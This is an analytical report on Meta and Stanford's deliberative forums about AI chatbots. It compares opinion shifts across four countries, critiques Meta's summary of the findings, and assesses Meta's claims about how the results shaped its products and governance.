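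Brazilians were the most positive about AI and the least worried about fake news. They were also the most willing to let chatbots use online activity and to let users do as they liked. But their support for using past conversations without notice fell the most.

Germans objected most to the use of online activity and cared most about the human-rights exception. But they also gave the strongest support of the four countries to chatbots that respond to emotional cues, and a larger share of Germans than Americans thought AI had a positive impact.

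Spanish participants' opinions changed the most, accounting for 11 of the forum's 30 significant effects. They became more favourable both to human-like chatbots and to chatbots that keep to their purpose. American participants were the least positive about AI and the most divided, and the forum had the fewest significant effects on their opinions.

### Possible explanations

Prior use of chatbots explains very little of the differences between countries. Between 59.5 and 64.2 per cent of participants in each country had used one before the event. The largest gaps between American users and non-users were 20 to 30 points, so a 5-point difference in the share of users could shift a national figure by only about 1.5 points. Brazilians spent the most time with chatbots and Germans the least, and time spent may matter more than having ever tried one.

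Age looks more promising, because the average participant was 38.7 years old in Brazil and 51.6 in Germany. People over 54 made up 19.0 per cent of the Brazilian sample and 52.0 per cent of the German one, a difference of 33 points. That difference can produce only part of a national gap:

gap due to age = difference in the share of older people × gap between younger and older people

Chang and colleagues report that younger Americans were up to 40 points more favourable than older ones. If age made a 40-point difference in both countries, it would account for about 13 points (0.33 times 40) of the 32.9-point gap on online activity. To produce the whole gap, practically every younger participant would have had to support the proposal and practically every older one oppose it. Age also can't explain the 15-point difference between Spain and the United States on online activity, because the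 two samples had almost the same average age (46.3 and 47).

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Brazilians tend to give higher numbers than Germans for the same opinion, Brazil will seem more enthusiastic about everything. The results show some signs of this. Brazilians gave the event itself the highest ratings of the four countries, and their average rating across the 34 proposals was 6.45, compared with 6.09 in Spain, 6.01 in the United States and 5.83 in Germany. Since some of the proposals conflict with each other, a high average suggests a general tendency to approve.

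But that difference is about 0.6 points, while Brazil and Germany were 2.8 points apart on the use of online activity. Their rankings are a better test, because a habit of giving high numbers raises the scores of all the proposals without changing their order. Germans ranked the use of online activity fifth from the bottom of the 34 proposals, while Brazilians ranked it 18th from the bottom, in the middle. Only about half of Brazilians accepted that automation by chatbots saves companies time, against three quarters or more in the other countries, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they read.

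So there is probably some real national difference, at least on data, but calling it culture explains little. Brazil and Germany differ in language, income, history and experience of technology companies, and four countries are too few to separate their effects. European data protection law can't fully explain German caution, because Spain has the same law and was 26 points more favourable.

There is also reason to doubt that Brazilians as a whole are as enthusiastic as the forum's participants. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited:

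| Adults, early to mid 2025 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 48% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 37% | 53% | 38% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 17% | 19% | 10% |

Americans were pessimistic about AI in both surveys, but Brazilians had the most favorable view of it at the forum and one of the least favorable in the other survey. The surveys differed in their questions and dates. People can find AI useful in their own lives and still worry about where it is heading.

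How participants were recruited probably matters too. The forum recruited Brazilians from an online panel, while Pew interviewed them face to face, which let it reach people who are seldom online. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, and that only 22 per cent of Brazilians had heard a lot about it, compared with 51 per cent of Germans. The forum's Brazilian results may therefore reflect the views of people who are online more and more interested in AI than the population as a whole.

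### Differences within countries

On some questions, opinions differed more by age than by country. Chang and colleagues write that, before the discussions, Americans aged 45 and over differed significantly from younger ones on almost every proposal. On romance, the age gap among Americans was 20 to 40 points. The largest gap between countries was 12 points, and it nearly vanished over the weekend.

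The American average of 4.40 describes neither younger nor older Americans well, whether these figures are shares or ratings multiplied by ten. If the gap was 30 points, the middle of the range, then in shares about 53 per cent of younger Americans and 23 per cent of older ones would have supported romance with notice. In ratings, the younger group would have averaged about 6 and the older group about 3.

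Age mattered less elsewhere, and in different ways. After the discussions, Brazilians aged 45 and over were 7 to 15 points less favourable to offensive chatbots than younger Brazilians. In Germany, the gap on offensive content and human-like design widened over the weekend between 18-to-24-year-olds and everyone else, mostly because the younger group became more favourable. That group made up only 7 per cent of the German sample, or about 28 people.

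Some of the reported differences by education are based on even fewer people. Spanish participants with no more than primary education were 30 to 40 points less favourable to predictable information chatbots than other Spanish participants, but there were only four of them (0.98 per cent of the sample). The corresponding American group, which agreed less with almost every proposal, had 11 people.

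### After 2023

Germany, Spain and Brazil have not taken part in any of the later forums described here, so only the American figures can be followed over time. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on a November 2025 forum about AI glasses asked 319 Americans the same question about AI's impact:

| Americans who see a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
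| 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Change | −11.6 points | −7.2 points |

The report's text gives the decline as 9.7 points, from 54.4% to 47.2%, but those figures are 7.2 points apart. The same sentence attributes the 2025 result to the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, while the table attributes it to the forum on AI glasses and other wearables. Meta lists these as separate events, both held in India and the United States in November 2025.

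The 11.6-point fall is the better measure of the trend, because participants answered before either event could influence them. Chance alone would not easily produce a fall that large in samples of this size. The 7.2-point fall is less certain, and it also reflects the effects of two different weekend events, one about chatbots and one about glasses.

Discussion made people more positive at each forum, including in all five countries of the 2024 forum, where the rise ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Agreement that AI would make people feel less lonely rose in every country in 2023 but fell at the 2024 forum, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

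Large international surveys partly match the forum's results. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more positive and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This pattern fits the forum's results for Brazil and the United States better than Pew's survey does. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and jobs than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed, and were the most likely to expect AI to harm their economy.

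Germans seem to have become more positive about AI between 2022 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points over that period. Ipsos finds that attitudes in general have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is unclear when the American decline in Stanford's figures occurred.

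The American age divide did not reappear in 2025, when the Stanford lab found no statistically significant differences by age in how Americans rated the proposals on AI glasses. The sample was smaller and the subject was different, so this doesn't show that older and younger Americans now agree about chatbots. The earlier divide may have had more to do with romance and human-like machines than with AI in general.

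Support for safeguards has lasted better than general optimism. In 2025, 85.5 per cent of the American participants wanted AI glasses to record only when the wearer told them to, and 16.0 per cent would let them record without being told to. Participants at the 2024 forum, like those in 2023, were more willing to accept an AI agent's help with relationships if the other person knew about it.

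## How the results were summarised and what Meta says it did with them

Most people who heard about the forum probably read a summary, not Stanford's full report. Broxmeyer published Meta's summary, which listed four key findings, on the day the full results came out. The findings on AI's positive impact and on human-like chatbots are mostly accurate. The one on past conversations is half right, and the last relies on a figure that doesn't measure opinion.

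### Meta's four findings

Meta wrote that a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact. That is correct for the second survey, although the American share was just under half before the weekend. The share rose in all four countries, and Meta wrote that this happened "through deliberations". Without control group figures for this question, nobody can tell how much of the rise the deliberations caused.

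Meta worded its finding on human-like chatbots more carefully. It wrote that a majority accepted them after deliberating, as long as people are informed, but didn't claim that the deliberations were the reason. The American majority was slim, at 51.7 per cent. Participants rated whether chatbots "should" be as human-like as possible, while Meta wrote, more mildly, that they "can be" human-like. Some people would presumably allow human-like chatbots without wanting companies to aim for them, so acceptance in Meta's sense may have been higher than the tables show.

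Meta correctly said that a majority wanted chatbots to be able to use past conversations as long as people are informed. It also said that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations", which is true only of Spain. The share in favour rose in Spain and the United States and fell in Brazil and Germany. Chang and colleagues also write that support rose only in Spain and the United States. Only the Spanish effect is significant after subtracting the control group's change, and nearly half of that effect comes from a fall in the control group's rating.

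Meta may have pooled the four countries' results. Among all 1,545 participants, support rose by about 4 percentage points, from 73.7 to 77.8 per cent. But Stanford asks readers not to treat the forum as one sample, and the average of the four countries' effects is only 0.14 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Meta could have made a stronger claim about the version that also lets users delete their chat history, because support for it rose in every country and the effect was significant in three.

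The fourth finding was that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. The only national change of that size in Stanford's tables is on the knowledge quiz, where the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot's hallucinations are rose from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent. That question tests knowledge rather than perspective. On the proposals, the largest change in any answer was a 16.1-point rise in American opposition to using past conversations without notice. The largest change in support was a 16-point rise in Spain on human-like design.

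Meta also wrote that opinions often moved toward consensus, and the results support this. The spread of ratings fell on 40 of 44 questions, and it fell somewhat more than in the control group.

None of the four findings mentions a proposal that participants rejected. Opposition to using past conversations without notice rose by 11 to 16 points in every country, the forum's most consistent effect, but Meta's list omits it. The list also omits privacy, although Chang and colleagues report that participants stressed privacy, data security and openness about how companies use data when the organisers asked what they wanted to tell technology companies. Broxmeyer did write, in general terms, that people want developers to build with transparency and control in mind.

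### Stanford's announcement and the press

Alice Siu, associate director of the Deliberative Democracy Lab, said in Stanford CDDRL's announcement that the shift towards a positive view of AI was "especially notable among those previously unfamiliar" with it. This may well be true, but readers can't check it because the published tables break down the figures on AI's impact only by country. According to the announcement, the control groups also ensured that the outcomes "accurately reflected" the effects of deliberation. That claim is too strong, given how many of the people invited never took part.

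Social Media Today repeated three of Meta's findings but left out the supposed rise in agreement on past conversations and the 20.5 per cent figure, so its list was more accurate than Meta's. It described the results as feedback from "actual users". If that means chatbot users, the description is wrong for more than a third of participants, who had never tried a chatbot when they took the first survey.

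MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded more broadly that people become more receptive to generative AI the more they talk about it. This fits the rise in positive views of AI's impact, but support fell in all four countries for the proposals that would have given companies or users the most freedom, which were using past conversations without notice and letting users do anything legal with a chatbot, informed or not. Participants seem to have become keener on the technology and more particular about how it should behave.

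MediaPost's commentary suggested that the industry could benefit from teaching consumers through advertising and public-service announcements. The forum is weak evidence for that because its participants heard both sides of each proposal, which an advertising campaign would probably not present.

### "As long as people are informed"

Two of Meta's four findings end with this condition, and it has become the usual summary of the forum. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, calls it a "recurring theme" of Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums that people are open to various uses of chatbots "as long as they're properly informed". (She gives the two forums' combined size as 1,500 people from six countries, but Meta's own figures add up to 2,432 from nine.)

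The table puts the summary to the test. It shows the share in favour after the weekend, in per cent, for proposals with and without notice:

| Proposal | Notice to the user | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations | No | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Use past conversations | Yes | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| Be as human-like as possible | No | 23.6 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
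| Be as human-like as possible | Yes | 63.4 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Offensive responses, assistants | Not mentioned | 37.3 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 38.3 |
| Offensive responses, all chatbots | Yes | 49.7 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Any use within legal bounds | Not required | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 |
| Any use, including romance | Yes | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |

The summary is fair on past conversations and human-like design. Support for using past conversations was roughly 40 to 50 percentage points higher if users were notified, and support for human-like design was 33 to 43 points higher. In every country, this raised support for each from a minority to a majority. At least 40 per cent of participants in each country therefore supported the use of past conversations only if users were notified.

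Notice made much less difference to support for offensive responses, although the two proposals on these responses cover different kinds of chatbot. Only about 37 per cent of participants in each country supported allowing romance, even with notice. In every country, this proposal was less popular than the one to allow any legal use, which didn't require notice, so what a proposal allowed could evidently matter more than whether the user knew about it.

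The two proposals on responding to users' feelings, which required notice, also won majorities in every country. A more accurate summary would be that most participants accepted chatbots that remember conversations, act like people and respond to emotions, provided users know, but that even with notice, romance did not get majority support and offensive content barely did.

Meta and Stanford don't always word the condition on participants' support the same way. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in the 2024 forum supported AI agents remembering their conversations, "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. Meta reports the same finding with "as long as". Stanford's wording suggests that many people would accept memory anyway but like it better with safeguards, while Meta's makes the safeguards a requirement and so sets a stricter standard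 for Meta.

### One rating for two questions

The proposals with notice each combine a practice with a condition, but participants could give them only one number. Suppose three people rate the use of past conversations with notice at 8:

- Marta likes chatbots to remember things and wouldn't mind if nobody told her.
- Jonas likes it too, but only if he knows about it.
- Lucía would rather chatbots forgot everything. She expects companies to keep records anyway and wants them to be open about it.

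All three count as supporters in the favour share. Diego dislikes chat records so much that notice would not make them acceptable to him, so he gives the proposal a 1. That makes him an opponent, although he may want notice more than any of the three.

The forum's paired proposals partly solve this. Marta would stand out because she would also rate the version without notice highly. But Jonas and Lucía would both rate it low, so their ratings wouldn't distinguish someone who wants a chatbot that remembers from someone who is resigned to one. That would take two separate questions: whether chatbots should remember conversations at all, and whether they must tell users if they do.

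The wording of the versions without notice may also have lowered support, because "even if the user is not informed" draws attention to secrecy and sounds like an accusation. Human-like design is the only subject in the table for which the forum also asked a plain question that didn't mention notice. Support on the plain question was 25 to 35 points higher than for the version without notice, and only 8 to 18 points lower than for the version with it. Mentioning the lack of notice seems to have lowered support more than mentioning notice raised it. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the plain question used a different answer format and didn't say "as possible", but the 40-to-50-point gap on past conversations may have a similar explanation.

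### What Meta says it changed

Meta last updated its account of the forum's influence in March 2026. It writes that the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in the design of its generative AI products, and gives these examples:

| Subject | What Meta says the forum did | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Guided features that tell users what the AI does and what data it uses | Majorities for notice on data and human-like design |
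| Memory | Informed the company's strategy on what chatbots remember | 74 to 84 per cent for using past conversations with notice |
| Default behaviour | Helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents | 66 to 73 per cent for predictable and inoffensive by default |
| Vulnerable users | Informed product strategy | No proposal on this |

The first three examples match what participants said. Meta calls the result on memory an "overwhelming consensus", which somewhat overstates the support, since about a quarter of German and American participants did not support the proposal. However, only 5 to 14 per cent opposed it, and the others who did not support it were in the middle or had no opinion.

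The example about vulnerable users presumably comes from the conversations. It is hard to reconcile with the internal guidelines that Reuters reported on in 2025, which had let Meta's chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children. Meta doesn't say when the forum influenced it on this point, so it may be describing changes made after that report.

Meta might have built the same notifications and chosen the same default without the forum, so the fact that they match the results doesn't show that the forum made a difference. ChatGPT also stores memories and lets users delete them, and OpenAI developed those features without Meta's forum.

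To confirm the claim about the neutral default, an outsider would need to know when the team made its decision, which other defaults it had considered, and which of the forum's results it had seen by then. A dated design document would help a lot, as would an account from a team member who had argued unsuccessfully for a livelier default. Before anyone could check the claim about notifications, Meta would have to say which ones it means.

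Meta has been more specific about its 2022 forum on the metaverse. Meta says in its overview of the series that this forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. Anyone can check whether mute assist exists and what it does, but not whether Meta would have added it without the forum. Seventeen months after the 2024 forum, Meta's page on it names no product change.

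The vagueness is partly deliberate. Meta writes that it chose foundational questions for 2023 so that it could return to the answers over time and apply them to many products. It also looks for topics that affect "an entire governance category", not just a single product. This is a sensible way to get lasting advice in a field that changes every few months, but it also makes it very hard to show that Meta has ignored the advice.

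The most convincing evidence that the forum influenced Meta would be a case where Meta followed results that went against its commercial interest. A good candidate is the proposal to ask people for permission to use their online activity, which had majority support in all four countries and would probably leave Meta with less data. Meta doesn't say in its examples whether it acted on this proposal.

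### Who set the questions

Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI team and governance team chose the topics together with Stanford. Canning Malkin, a researcher and founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told the publication that public bodies similarly fit deliberation into the politics of the moment, which puts a "ceiling" on it before anyone selects the participants or experts. For Malkin, setting the agenda raises the question of who ultimately holds power. Democracy Technologies argued that the problem is worse when a private firm is in charge.

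The proposals on past conversations show how this can matter. All three gave the same purpose for using them, "to offer the best user experience". A company might also want to use conversations to train its models or choose which advertisements to show, and people could easily accept the first purpose but reject the others. None of the tabulated proposals covered training or advertising. Majority support for using past conversations with notice therefore doesn't show whether people would accept those uses, which are at least as important to a company that depends on advertising revenue.

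The gap could have innocent explanations, since the guiding question was about how chatbots should engage with users, and 38 proposals were already a lot for one weekend. Stanford and the advisory committee also provided some protection against a slanted agenda, but participants could not add proposals of their own.

### What Meta promised to do with the answers

When Meta announced the forum, Clegg promised to publish the findings, and the company did so. He was more cautious about acting on them, writing that the principles "could then help inform our systems". Democracy Technologies noted that there was no prior agreement on any specific follow-up.

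Governments that hold such events usually make a formal agreement with participants. This may only be a promise to consider the recommendations, and in several cases little or nothing has come of it. But voters can punish a government for ignoring its own citizens' panel, which they can't do to a company.

Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that this was "a fair question". Rose said that a company was a new actor in this field, and that people who value deliberative democracy would understandably want to see that it was committed to using the results. Rose also called Meta's commitment "very real" and said that basing its products on more diverse and democratic input could only be a good thing. In these replies, Rose accepted the concern but offered nothing that participants could hold Meta to.

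Meta had already made a stronger commitment to its Oversight Board than to the forum. The board, founded in 2020, rules on disputed decisions about content on Meta's platforms, and the company has pledged to carry out those rulings unless doing so would break the law. A similar pledge would be harder to make for the forum, because majority support for a broad principle doesn't specify what engineers should build. As a compromise, Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta commit to a specific form of response before the next forum. For example, Meta could promise to state within a year, for each proposal with majority support in every country, whether it had adopted it and why.

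Along with the results of the 2024 forum, the Stanford lab announced several changes in response to feedback. Meta would publish more about how it uses the results. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what the organisers had learned and how Meta had responded. Meta would also support independent researchers from around the world in studying the data.

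These changes address some of the participants' confusion in 2023 about what would happen to their answers. They also fit what the participants asked for. The Behavioral Insights Team reported that, towards the end of the forum, participants urged technology companies to keep holding such events and to be transparent. But Meta still decides what to report about its own conduct, and the changes don't give participants or outsiders a say in the agenda. The industry-wide forum of 2025 brought in five other companies. Although all six have products to sell, the wider group makes it harder for any one company to steer the questions.

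Publishing the results has made them useful to people outside Meta, as Clegg had hoped. Hewitt and colleagues combined the American results with those of other Stanford polls on subjects such as climate and democratic reform to build a benchmark of how chatbots influence opinion.

Siu, whose lab runs the forums, has since argued that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants companies to make public input a regular part of product development and policymakers to create incentives for it. Her lab would presumably get more work if they did, but she is also conceding that projects like her own depend too much on companies' goodwill. She doesn't say what the incentives should be, but a legal duty to respond publicly to the results would at least address the concern that Rose called fair.
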